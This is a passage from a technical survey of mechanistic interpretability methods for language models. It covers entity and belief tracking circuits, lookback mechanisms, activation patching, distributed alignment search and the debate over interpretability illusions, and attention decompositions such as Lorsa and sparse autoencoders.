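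The logit lens can also miss most of what makes a vector work. Hendel and colleagues applied it to a French-to-English task vector in LLaMA 13B and found "English" among the top words. But when Todd and colleagues built a vector with the same top 100 words as their antonym vector, the new vector scored 4.8%, compared with 48.2% for the original.

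## Tracking entities and beliefs: path patching and whole-state patching

To answer questions about a text, a language model has to track which things belong together, such as which object is in which box, and researchers call this binding. Some have studied it by path patching single heads and others by patching whole residual-stream states. The tasks are similar, but the first head-level circuit came from a 7-billion-parameter model, while the whole-state experiments used models with up to 405 billion parameters.

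### The entity-tracking circuit

Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, gave Llama-7B prompts that listed the objects in seven boxes, with statements such as "The apple is in Box F", and ended with an incomplete sentence such as "Box F contains the". The model named the right object 66% of the time, compared with 14% for guessing among the seven. The counterfactual inputs had the same format but random objects, box labels and questions. Working backwards from the output, the researchers kept the 90 heads whose paths mattered most, then dropped those that contributed less than 1%, which left 72 heads in four groups.

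| Group | Heads | Where they act | What they do |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | Last token | Attend to the right object and copy it to the output |
| B | 7 | Last token | Fetch the object's position in the list from the queried label |
| C | 20 | Queried label | Fetch that position from the label's earlier mention |
| D | 5 | Label's earlier mention | Collect information from that part of the list |

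Groups D, C and B pass information through values. Group B's output then changes group A's queries, which makes group A's heads attend to the right object. The object's name therefore goes straight from its own token to the last token, without passing through the box label.

To find out what each group carries, Prakash and colleagues chose inputs where different kinds of information would lead to different answers. Suppose the original sentence puts a document in Box X, a pot in Box Y and a cross in Box Z, and asks about Box X. The counterfactual sentence lists a book, a cup and a computer, and asks about the third box. If the patched heads carry the object, the answer should become "computer". If they carry its position, the answer should become "cross", the third object in the original sentence. In tests like this, all 40 heads in group A carry the object, while 5 of the 7 in group B and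 14 of the 20 in group C carry its position. Group D did not respond to any of the tests, so its role is inferred from where its heads attend.

With all other heads set to their averages, the circuit was as accurate as the full Llama-7B. The same heads recovered 97% of the accuracy of Vicuna-7B, a version of the model fine-tuned on conversations, and 88% to 89% of the accuracy of two versions fine-tuned on arithmetic. The arithmetic models were better at the task, with 82% accuracy, and their own circuits had 175 heads. Copying the outputs of their group A heads into Llama-7B raised its accuracy to theirs, so fine-tuning seems to have strengthened a mechanism that already existed.

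The 72-head circuit is incomplete. With group A removed from both, the full model still answered 19% of the questions correctly and the circuit got none right, perhaps because the full model has backup heads. Some heads also seem to lower accuracy, since keeping only the 175 heads from one of the arithmetic models raised Llama-7B's accuracy from 66% to 77%.

Whole-state patching could separate most of these groups. According to the published list, their heads occupy 28 layer-position cells, and only the last-token cells at layers 14, 16 and 19 mix groups, with heads from both A and B. Token positions also separate different uses of the same head, such as 11.23, which appears in groups B, C and D because it acts at three positions. Counting each head once, the circuit has 67 heads.

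### Pointers, addresses and payloads

*Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) studied a related task, mainly by patching whole states. In one story, Bob fills a bottle with beer, and then Carla fills a cup with coffee. The model has to say what Carla believes the cup contains. It should answer "unknown" if the question is about something a character has not seen.

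In the mechanism they propose, the model marks each character, container and drink as the first or second of its kind. These marks are called ordering IDs. The model then answers in two steps, each of which they call a lookback. A lookback has three parts:

- The pointer is information at a later token about what to look for.
- The address is matching information at an earlier token.
- The payload is what attention copies from the earlier token once the pointer and address match.

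In terms of a head's computation, the pointer would contribute to the query, the address to the key and the payload to the value. For the question about Carla's cup, the two lookbacks work like this:

| | Binding lookback | Answer lookback |
|---|---|---|
| Pointer at the last token | Second character, second container | Second drink |
| Address at "coffee" | Second character, second container | Second drink |
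| Payload at "coffee" | Second drink | The word "coffee" |

The payload of the binding lookback becomes the pointer of the answer lookback. The model could instead have copied the word "coffee" directly in the first step, so Prakash and colleagues needed an experiment to determine whether that step copies an ordering ID or the word itself.

### An answer from neither run

The answer to the original story's question is "coffee", the second drink. In the counterfactual story, Carla acts first and fills the cup with tea, and both drinks are new. The question is the same, but the answer is "tea", the first drink. In Llama-3-70B, Prakash and colleagues replaced the last token's state in the original run with its state from the counterfactual run, one layer at a time.

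| Layers patched | Answer | What the patched state seems to carry |
|---|---|---|
| 34–52 | Beer | "The first drink" |
| After 56 | Tea | The word itself |

The change to "tea" occurred in all 80 cases they tested. The change to "beer" is more informative, because neither run gives that answer without a patch and the counterfactual story never mentions beer. The patched state must have carried something like "the first drink" rather than the word itself, and later layers used this to find "beer" in the original story. Retrieval therefore happens between layers 52 and 56.

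This experiment needs only one write to the residual stream at one position, so a plugin like vLLM-Lens could run it. By itself, it does not show what "first" refers to, because the first character always uses the first container and the first drink. A patched state that carried "the first character" would also lead to "beer".

### Moving the addresses

To test the binding lookback, Prakash and colleagues used a counterfactual story with the same people, containers and drinks, but with its two sentences in the opposite order. They copied the state at each drink in the counterfactual story into the state at the same drink in the original. This gave "beer" the ordering IDs of the second sentence and "coffee" those of the first. If the question about Carla makes the model look for the second character and container, it should now answer "beer". It did so most reliably when they patched layers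 33 to 38.

It is less clear why the effect should weaken after layer 38. In the proposed mechanism, the answer lookback also relies on ordering IDs at the drinks, and it doesn't happen until layers 52 to 56, so swapping the states at layer 45 should redirect the answer too.

Another experiment traced the ordering IDs back to the characters and containers. The counterfactual story reversed their order and changed the drinks. Prakash and colleagues patched the states at the characters and containers, so that Carla's state marked her as first instead of second. This alone should not change the answer, because the model copies the new IDs to both the question and the drinks, where they still match. To break the match, they also kept the drinks' states at their original values.

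| Intervention | ID the question looks for | ID at "beer" | ID at "coffee" | Predicted answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Second | First | Second | Coffee |
| Patch characters and containers | First | Second | First | Coffee |
| Same patch, drinks held fixed | First | First | Second | Beer |

As predicted, patching layers 20 to 34 produced "beer" when the drinks were held fixed and had little effect otherwise. A patch that changed only characters and containers would have made those states look irrelevant. Holding the drinks fixed takes extra runs with a tool that needs every addition specified in advance.

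### When one character can see another

Prakash and colleagues also added sentences that specified whether each character could see the other's actions. If Bob can see Carla, the model should answer with what Bob believes about her cup instead of "unknown". They took activations from a story where the observer could see the other character and patched them into one where the observer could not.

| States replaced | Layers at which the answer changes |
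|---|---|
| Sentences about visibility | 10–23 |
| Question and answer tokens | After 31 |
| Both | From 10 onwards |

Neither patch works alone at layers 24 to 30. Prakash and colleagues attribute this to a third lookback, in which patching only one place leaves the pointer and address mismatched. Patching both restores the match.

The evidence for this explanation is weaker than for the answer lookback. The same gap would appear if the model simply copied the visibility information gradually over several layers, because halfway through, neither place alone would contain enough of the new information. The combined patch would also succeed in that case, because it replaces the information in both places. Prakash and colleagues were also unsure what the payload was. Blocking attention between sentences suggested that it was the ordering ID of the character being observed, but with only two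 characters they could not settle this.

The main whole-state results held in Llama-3.1-405B and Qwen2.5-14B. Qwen showed the same pattern with three characters, containers and drinks when the characters could not see each other. On BigToM, an existing collection of stories about beliefs, Llama-3-70B again carried a pointer at layers 33 to 51 and the answer after layer 59, but the information was in different parts of the state than in the restaurant stories. The sequence of steps may therefore generalise better than the exact vectors.

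### What well-chosen inputs can replace

Patching a whole state at an earlier token normally mixes the effects of its keys and values. Prakash and colleagues avoided part of this problem by choosing which information differed between the runs.

| Role | What differs between the runs | What stays the same | Sign that the role matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query | Order that the last token looks for | Words available in the story | Answer moves to the story's other drink |
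| Key | Order marked at each drink | The drink's own word | Answer moves to the story's other drink |
| Value | Word already retrieved at the last token | Words available in the story | Answer comes from the counterfactual story |

This method works without hooking any query, key or value, but it requires a hypothesis precise enough to predict a different answer for each role. It also separates the roles only partly. In the binding lookback, swapping the drinks' states moves the address and the payload together, so it doesn't show which of them had the effect.

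The answer lookback must involve attention, since the word "beer" has to reach the last token from an earlier position. But the experiments give only indirect evidence that heads find the word by matching a pointer in the query with an address in the key. An MLP might first turn the ordering ID into something else, or heads in several layers might each do part of the lookup.

The experiments also do not show which heads act or how many. Prakash and colleagues ranked heads by how strongly their query or value weights read from learned parts of the state. As they expected, the highest-ranked heads were in later layers, but they did not patch those heads individually. The ranking requires the model's weights.

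In *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, Steele, Wen and Han (2026) told models, for example, that Anna believed a cup was blue when it was really red. They located a part of the question's state that selects belief or reality. They suggest that this part may be close to the pointer in a lookback, but say that only a test on queries and keys could establish this. They also found that the part of the state that holds the colour affects answers about reality about as much as answers about belief, so the stored value itself does not seem to be marked as a belief.

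### Testing the match between queries and keys

Oh and Demberg (2026), in *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking*, ran such a test on a box-swapping task. For example, the prompt places a rabbit in Box R and a sock in Box S, then gives an instruction to swap their contents. When asked what Box R contains, the model should answer "sock".

The first experiments used whole-state patching. Information about the sock went directly from its first mention to the last token, while information about the boxes passed through the swap instruction. This suggested that the model works out where to look when it reaches the question, rather than building an updated list after the swap.

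Path patching then reduced the mechanism to 38 of Gemma-2-9B's 672 heads. This circuit scored 89%, compared with 100% for the full model and 34% for random sets of heads. One group of heads at the last token seemed to select the location. When Oh and Demberg gave those heads the attention pattern from an input whose answer was in the other location, the logit of "rabbit" rose by 6.79. When the other input differed only in its objects, the logit of its answer, "egg", rose by 0.26.

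To test the matching directly, they estimated how queries and keys differ between locations and shifted them by that difference. Shifting only the queries or only the keys should redirect attention, but shifting both should leave it unchanged, for the same reason that, in the story about Bob and Carla, patching the characters without holding the drinks fixed did not change the answer. The table gives the change in the log ratio of attention to the new and old locations.

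| What they shifted | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Queries | 2.66 | 0.18 |
| Keys | 2.08 | 1.20 |
| Both | −0.12 | 0.98 |
| Random direction | −0.28 | 0.17 |

Gemma-2-9B behaved as the matching account predicts. In Llama-3.1-8B, shifting the queries had no more effect than a random change, and shifting both queries and keys did not cancel the effect of shifting the keys. Llama may store location information in its queries in a form that simple averages miss, or it may use a different mechanism. This leaves some doubt about whether the matching account holds for the larger Llama models in the lookback study, where no one has shifted queries and keys separately.

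Attention can also move without changing the answer. Shifting only the keys at Gemma's box labels changed the attention ratio by 1.92 but changed the difference between the two answers' logits by only 0.04. A researcher who patched whole states and looked only at the answer would miss the change in attention.

Hooks on keys and values, when available, separate their roles more cleanly. *How VLMs Plan What's Next* (2026) studies models that read letters from panels in an image. When the heads that read the image received another image's keys, the answer stayed the same in 93.2% of cases. When they received the other image's values, the model gave that image's letter for the same panel in 93.7% of cases. When they received both, it did so in 87.9%. Patching whole states at the image tokens would most resemble this last intervention. It would show that the letter comes from those tokens, but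 not that the keys contribute only its location.

### Three kinds of pointer in one state

In the lookback stories, the model seems to find an answer by its place in the order. In *Mixing Mechanisms*, Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) tested whether this still works with longer lists. They designed pairs of inputs so that a single whole-state patch at the last token could reveal several ways of retrieving an answer.

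Suppose the original text says that Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie and Tim loves tea, and asks what Tim loves. In the counterfactual text, Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam and Tim loves tea. It asks what Ann loves, so its answer is "pie". After the patch, the original run's answer depends on what the patched state carries:

| Information in the patched state | Answer |
|---|---|
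| Position: the second pair | Jam |
| Name in the question: Ann | Ale |
| Reference to the answer: pie | Pie |
| Nothing that affects retrieval | Tea |

Gur-Arieh and colleagues call these mechanisms positional, lexical and reflexive. The reflexive one is useful when the answer appears earlier in the text than the word the question mentions. For example, the answer to "Who loves pie?" is "Ann", which comes before "pie" in the text. Attention runs only backwards, so the state at "Ann" cannot record that "pie" comes later. The state at "pie" can store a reference to "Ann" instead, and the model can retrieve it when processing the question.

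The answer "pie" could also mean that the patched state already contained the word. To rule this out, the researchers changed the counterfactual answer to "cod", which appears nowhere in the original text. Patching the same layer as before did not make the model answer "cod", but patching one layer later did, so the earlier state contained a reference that the model still had to look up.

With 20 groups (pairs or triples) in the text, the positional mechanism was reliable only near the beginning and end of the list. In the middle, it accounted for about 20% of answers. Many other answers came from neighbouring groups, as if the position had become imprecise, and the lexical and reflexive mechanisms explained most of the rest. The lexical mechanism mattered more when the answer came last in its group, and the reflexive mechanism mattered more when it came first. The pattern was similar in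 nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters.

They then fitted a formula to the results. If the three mechanisms point to groups $i_P$, $i_L$ and $i_R$, the score for the answer in group *i* is

$$Y_i = w_{\text{pos}}\,\mathcal{N}(i \mid i_P, \sigma^2) + w_{\text{lex}}\,\mathbf{1}[i = i_L] + w_{\text{ref}}\,\mathbf{1}[i = i_R]$$

The first term is a bell curve centred on the indicated position, and its width σ varies with that position. Each of the other two terms adds to the score of one group, by an amount that also depends on the group's place in the list. On Gemma-2-2B, the formula's predictions had a similarity of 0.95 to the patched model's probabilities, where 1 is a perfect match. A version that always chose exactly the indicated position scored 0.44, slightly worse than giving every group the same probability.

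Gur-Arieh and colleagues therefore separated three kinds of information in one state without isolating a head. These patches don't show whether the same heads use all three kinds or different heads use each. Their result also limits how far the lookback experiments generalise. In a story with two drinks, each drink is either first or last, and position works best in those two places. The answer experiment could also detect only positional retrieval. If the patched state had carried the name "Carla", the model would still have answered "coffee", and a reference to "tea" would have matched nothing in the original story.

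*Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models* (2026) also objects that earlier accounts treat binding as one-dimensional. In ordinary text, one person may have an employer, a home town and a favourite drink, so the model has to find the right relation as well as the right person. The paper proposes that the model's activations form a grid with one cell for each entity-relation pair.

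### Adding and removing objects

*Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* compares how CodeLlama-13B handles objects in the initial list of boxes and objects added by a later instruction, such as "Put the watch into Box 1". Path patching found the same four groups of heads for both kinds of object, with many of the same heads in groups A and B but very few in C and D. Yet patching the last token's state in the middle layers transferred positional information about both kinds, and the same parts of the state worked for both. Whole-state patching alone would therefore show one shared signal without revealing that mostly different heads had supplied it.

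Residual states were more useful for studying removal. A search for the circuit behind instructions like "Remove the jar from Box 2" failed, but classifiers trained on residual states detected a signal at the object's token that marked the object as removed. Erasing this signal made the model include the object in its answer again. Because the signal did not specify a box, if the hat is in Box 3 and the instruction is to remove it from Box 0, the model should wrongly leave it out of Box 3. CodeLlama-13B made this mistake in 84% of such cases and Llama-3.1-70B in 49%. Erasing the signal at a single layer corrected 66% of CodeLlama's mistakes and 59% of Llama's.

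## Patching learned directions instead of heads

A researcher can patch selected directions in the state instead of the whole state or a single head. If a model stores a name's position along one direction and its identity along another, a patch could change the position without changing the identity, regardless of which heads wrote them. Prakash and colleagues patched learned parts of the state this way in their lookback study.

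### Distributed alignment search

Let *v* be a direction of length 1, *x* the original state and *x̃* the counterfactual one. Patching along *v* gives

$$x + (\tilde{x}\cdot v - x\cdot v)\,v$$

For example, if *v* = (0.6, 0.8), the original state (5, 0) and the counterfactual state (0, 5) have components 3 and 4 along *v*. The patch therefore adds (4 − 3)*v* = (0.6, 0.8) to the original state, producing (5.6, 0.8). This state has component 4 along *v* and is unchanged in the perpendicular direction. To patch several directions at once, a researcher multiplies both states by a rotation matrix, replaces the first few coordinates of the original with those of the counterfactual, and rotates back.

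The difficulty is finding the right rotation. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) introduced a method for learning it, called distributed alignment search (DAS):

1. Write the hypothesis as a small program with named variables. In the indirect-object task, one variable might record whether the repeated name came first or second.
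2. Choose pairs of inputs. For each pair, work out what the program would output on the original input if this variable had its value from the counterfactual input.
3. Swap the chosen coordinates in the model and compare its output with the program's.
4. Adjust the rotation by gradient descent until the outputs match as often as possible, keeping the model's own weights fixed. Then test the rotation on new pairs.

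Interchange accuracy is the share of matching outputs. The method found a perfect match in each of its first two experiments, one for whether two things are equal and one for whether one word entails another. But the entailment representation consisted of smaller representations of the words' identities, so a perfect score does not guarantee that the model stores the variable as a single unit.

*Interpretability at Scale* (2023) describes a later version of the method that learns how many coordinates to swap, and *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes one that allows any invertible function in place of the rotation.

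Learning a direction requires gradients, which inference engines like vLLM do not normally compute. A researcher could estimate the gradient by nudging each dimension of the state separately, but in GPT-2 small that takes 768 extra runs per pair of sentences at every training step. Applying a learned direction is much easier because the patch only adds a vector to the state. A researcher could train on a slower copy of the model and apply the result in a fast engine, but they would then have the weights and could recompute the heads anyway.

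### A patch that works through a dormant route

A learned direction can produce the predicted output without being something the model uses. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed this on the indirect-object task. They looked for the position signal, which determines whether the name movers avoid the first or the second name. They trained one direction at the last token in the residual stream after layer 8, and another in the 3,072 hidden values that layer 8's MLP multiplies by its output matrix. Wang and colleagues' circuit analysis had found no significant role for that MLP.

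The table gives the average drop in the logit difference when the patch reversed the position signal. A drop of 100% removes the model's preference for the right name, and a larger drop makes it favour the wrong one on average. The last column gives the share of answers that changed to the wrong name.

| What they patched | Drop in logit difference | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP hidden layer | −8% | 0.0% |
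| Learned direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without the part that cannot affect the output | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual state | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Learned direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |

Patching the entire MLP layer slightly helped the model, yet patching one direction inside it removed almost half of the logit difference. Makelov and colleagues explain this by splitting the direction into two parts:

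$$v = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2}}\,(v_{\text{disconnected}} + v_{\text{dormant}})$$

The disconnected part differs between the two inputs, but nothing later in the model uses it. The dormant part could change the output, but it has the same value on both inputs. Patching either part alone does not change the output. Patching along their sum writes some of the difference in the disconnected part into the dormant part.

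Their toy network turns an input *x* into three hidden values (*x*, 0, *x*), then outputs twice the second value plus the third, so the output equals *x*. The original input is 1 and the counterfactual input is 5.

| Patch | Hidden values | Output |
|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| First value only | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Second value only | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Third value only | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
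| Equal mixture of first and second | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

The network normally computes its answer through the third value. Patching the mixture produces the same answer through the second value, which is zero on every ordinary input.

This can easily happen in an MLP. The output matrix of each MLP in GPT-2 small maps 3,072 values to 768, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the hidden layer have no effect on anything later. Makelov and colleagues found an even more effective direction after replacing the MLP's weights with random ones, which is strong evidence that the effect does not depend on anything the MLP learned. They expect to find such directions in most MLP layers between two components that communicate through the residual stream.

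The residual stream is much less vulnerable because everything that earlier layers pass on at a position goes through it, so no signal can bypass the patch. They found no direction after layer 8 that all later components ignore. As a stricter check, they kept only the part of the learned direction that the three name movers' queries can read, and the patch still lowered the logit difference by 127.5%. They therefore recommend running DAS on the residual stream, which suits a researcher who has only those activations, although this check also used the heads' query weights.

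### The reply

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), some of whom helped invent DAS, object to calling these results illusions. In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, they accept that the patches work as described. They consider a dormant route a fact about the network's geometry that an interpretability method ought to find.

They also argue that removing the disconnected part is a bad test because it rejects directions that everyone considers genuine. In the toy network, the genuine direction is the third value, (0, 0, 1). Only the direction (0, 2, 1) affects the output, and the part of (0, 0, 1) along it is (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching with this shorter vector gives 1.8 instead of 5, so the genuine direction seems to fail.

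That figure comes from a vector shorter than 1, but the patching formula requires a length of exactly 1. Patching with the rescaled vector changes the output to 5. (Wu and colleagues write that rescaling would make the apparent failure worse, but by this arithmetic it makes the failure less severe.) The mixture also gives 5 after rescaling, because its connected part lies along the same line. The test therefore can't distinguish the genuine direction from the mixture in this network, with or without rescaling, which supports the broader objection.

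Another disagreement is about the size of the MLP effect. Wu and colleagues interpret a change in 4.2% of answers as a failure to find anything. They point out that the logit measure can exaggerate an effect. A patch that moves the probability of the right name from 0.505 to 0.5025 halves the logit difference without changing any answer. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components usually contribute to one signal. A component that reliably removes half of the logit difference therefore matters even if it never changes the answer alone, because three such components together would change it.

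Makelov and colleagues also reported the illusion for factual recall in GPT-2 XL, where they trained a separate direction for each pair of facts. Wu and colleagues consider this experiment uninformative because a direction trained on one pair only has to produce one known answer and probably would not work for other facts.

The two groups never settled whether a subspace whose effect normally cancels out should count as part of the model's mechanism. Makelov and colleagues admit that they have no definition of a true explanation, but they think it unlikely that every MLP between two communicating heads contains strong signals that happen to cancel exactly. The random-weights result makes their position the more convincing one for MLPs. The dispute hardly affects the residual stream, where both groups found the position signal. Patching along Wu and colleagues' direction there changed the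 answer as predicted in 70% of cases.

They also traced where the signal comes from. Interchange accuracy was 11% for the state entering layer 8, 48% for the output of its attention layer and 69% for the state leaving the block. With gradients, a researcher could reproduce all three figures from x_pre, x_mid and x_post. This locates the signal in an attention layer but doesn't distinguish between its heads. If two heads write along the same direction, no rotation can separate their contributions.

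### Causal variables in the MIB benchmark

Besides its circuit tests, the MIB benchmark has a track for methods that locate a variable inside an activation. Mueller and colleagues compared DAS with simpler methods on five tasks. They patched the residual stream for four of the tasks, but used the outputs of the four S-inhibition heads for the indirect-object task.

The table gives interchange accuracy at the best layer of Llama 3.1 8B for whole residual states and for directions found by DAS.

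| Task and variable | Whole state | DAS |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice: letter of the answer | 100% | 100% |
| Multiple choice: place of the answer in the list | 68% | 91% |
| Two-digit addition: whether to carry a one | 45% | 65% |
| Facts about cities: continent | 62% | 83% |
| Facts about cities: country | 53% | 64% |
| Facts about cities: language | 57% | 70% |

Patching the whole state works well when one layer holds the variable and little else that is relevant. By the later layers, the last token's state contains the letter the model is about to give, so patching in that state carries the letter with it. In the smaller Qwen 2.5, patching whole states also reached 99% on the answer's position in the list. It works less well on cities, where half of the prompts ask about the attribute that the patch should change and half ask about another. Replacing the state changes every attribute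 at once, so it gets roughly half of these prompts right.

DAS had an advantage over the other methods because it learns its directions from the hypothesised variable. A sparse autoencoder learns a large dictionary of directions, or features, without any hypothesis, and rewrites an activation as a sum of a few of them. Selecting among these features was generally no better than selecting among the activation's ordinary coordinates.

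The carrying variable remained hard to find. DAS's best result for it in Gemma 2 was 35%, which Mueller and colleagues describe as chance level. The models may not compute a carry, or they may store it non-linearly. Arad and colleagues report that non-linear methods later improved results on this track substantially.

On the indirect-object task, Mueller and colleagues tried to separate the position signal from the token signal. The best division by whole heads assigned position to heads 7.3, 7.9 and 8.6, and the token to head 8.10. Learned directions within the heads' outputs did better, reducing the squared error in the predicted logit difference from 2.45 to 2.20 for position and from 2.82 to 2.08 for the token. An error of 2.20 still means predictions were typically off by about 1.5 logits, so neither method separated the signals cleanly. The improvement suggests that single heads carry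 some of both signals, in which case even full access to heads would not separate them.

### Replacing a layer with thousands of small units

DAS divides what is in a state but does not show how attention put it there. Low-Rank Sparse Attention, or Lorsa, tries to do both. He, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, train a substitute for an entire attention layer that takes the same input and learns to predict the same output. The substitute consists of thousands of units, each of which reads one number from every earlier position and writes along one direction:

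$$z_i^h = \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}^h\,(x_j \cdot w_V^h), \qquad \text{output}_i = \sum_{h \,\in\, \text{top } K} z_i^h\, w_O^h$$

Here $a_{ij}^h$ is the unit's attention weight, and only the *K* units with the largest *z* contribute at a given position. He and colleagues replaced the 12 heads in each layer of Pythia-160M with about 6,000 units, 64 of them active at a time. In Llama 3.1 8B, they replaced each layer's 32 heads with about 32,000 units, 128 of them active at a time. Groups of units share query and key weights to save computation.

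Lorsa works about as well without the original weights. It left 11.3% of the variance in the layer's output unexplained when it started from random values, 11.2% when it started from the model's own query and key weights, and 12.4% when those weights were kept fixed. But it needs at least as many separate query-key pairs as the layer has heads, each at least as wide as a head, so someone who doesn't know the architecture would have to guess high on both.

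A researcher could therefore train Lorsa on saved residual states, with x_pre as the input and x_mid minus x_pre as the target. This would work for Llama but not for Pythia, whose parallel blocks don't expose the attention output separately. After training, the researcher could knock out a unit by subtracting $z_i^h w_O^h$ from x_mid, without hooking any head.

On Pythia-160M, He and colleagues found units that behave like several known types of head:

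- induction heads
- name movers
- copy suppression heads, like the negative name movers in GPT-2 small
- successor heads, which attend to a number and predict the next one
- attention sinks, which attend to the first token

The units are often more specific than heads. One unit performs induction only for the word "you", and its output comes in almost equal parts from heads 5.0 and 5.7. In Llama, three units fetch the first number in "36+62=". One responds to numbers from 27 to 43, another to numbers ending in 4, 5 or 6, and the third to numbers ending in 6, 7 or 8, so only 36 fits all three.

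The reconstruction is good but incomplete, and its quality varies between models. In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026), all the substitute layers explained more than 60% of the variance, with Lorsa doing worst in the middle layers. The units may therefore miss part of the behaviour under study. Most units never activate, and because units share query and key weights, it is uncertain whether each can be understood alone.

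Wang, Ge and colleagues (2025) found in *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs* that attention outputs effectively use only about 60% of the available dimensions, compared with about 90% for the residual stream. When they used the original weights to start Lorsa's units inside the subspaces that the original heads use, far fewer units stayed inactive and the reconstruction improved.

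The same finding counts against separating heads by solving equations from their sum. In a middle layer of Llama 3.1 8B, about a quarter of the independent directions in the attention output vary less than 1% as much as the strongest one. The 16-bit format that many models use has a resolution of about 1%, so rounding errors could hide the information in those directions.

### Autoencoders on attention outputs

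Sparse autoencoders can also divide an attention layer's output, though they are usually trained on per-head activations. In *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) concatenate the heads' weighted values, before the output matrix combines them, and train the autoencoder on the result. Each learned feature has one slice per head, and the slice's norm indicates how much that head contributes. If a feature's slices have norms 3, 1 and 0, the heads' shares are 75%, 25% and 0%.

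Someone with only the sum of the head outputs could still train an autoencoder on it, using x_mid minus x_pre. The published LlamaScope autoencoders include some trained on attention outputs. Kissane and colleagues expect this to find the same features, because the output matrix is a linear map, but it would no longer show how much each head contributes to a feature. An autoencoder describes what the layer wrote but, unlike Lorsa, does not learn which positions the information came from.

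In GPT-2 small, replacing a layer's attention output with the reconstruction kept 76% to 99% of that layer's benefit to prediction, usually with 20 or fewer active features. Kissane and colleagues sampled 30 features per layer and, judging by eye, could interpret about 80% of them.

They then used the features to investigate what the position signal consists of, which the head-level study of the indirect-object task had left open. Three important features in layer 5 responded to a repeated name according to whether its first mention came before or after the word "and". To test this without the autoencoder, they replaced the attention outputs of layers 5 and 6 at the second subject with outputs from altered sentences. Changing both names and adding filler text in two places, while keeping the repeated name on the same side of "and", preserved 93% of the logit difference. Changing only "and"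 to "alongside" preserved 43%.

That test replaces whole attention-layer outputs at one position, so x_pre and x_mid would be enough to run it. This whole-layer intervention confirmed a detail that the original analysis of 26 heads had missed.

### Are heads the right units?

If a function is spread over several heads, giving each head a role may be a mistake from the start. He and colleagues call this attention superposition, by analogy with the idea that networks store more features than they have neurons. For every Lorsa unit in Pythia-160M, they counted how many original heads it takes to account for 90% of the unit's output. About half of the units needed one head, a quarter needed two, and the rest needed three or more. (Elsewhere the same paper puts the share of units spread over several heads at about 25%, so the exact figure is uncertain.)

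Single heads also perform several functions. Kissane and colleagues inspected the ten features most associated with each of GPT-2 small's 144 heads and found that all ten were closely related in only 14 heads. Head 10.2, a backup name mover in the indirect-object circuit, also copies digits and helps to complete web addresses. Removing it hurt each of these two tasks more than removing any other head in its layer, which confirms that the head does both without relying on the autoencoder.

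Wu and colleagues likewise found the position signal spread across layer 8. A direction trained on any one head's output never changed the answer, and heads 8.6 and 8.10 together changed it in less than 20% of cases. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because interchange accuracy counts only changed answers, so a head that moved the logits halfway would score zero, and because the S-inhibition heads in layer 7 were still sending the original signal.

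The study that found so many heads with mixed roles also provides the best evidence for treating heads as units. GPT-2 small has two induction heads in layer 5, 5.1 and 5.5, which had looked redundant. The autoencoder features suggested that 5.1 specialises in longer matches, completing "A B C … A B" with C, while 5.5 needs only one matching token. Kissane and colleagues checked this on real text by changing one word so that only one token still matched. Head 5.1's average attention to the predicted token fell from 0.55 to 0.05, while 5.5's stayed at 0.43.

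Some functions are also concentrated in one head. When He and colleagues measured how much each head in Pythia-160M contributes to induction, head 5.0 scored 4.00 and the next highest scored 0.89.

Lorsa could in principle learn separate units for long and short matches from whole-layer states alone. Patching those states would not distinguish heads 5.1 and 5.5, because it shows only the sum of their outputs.
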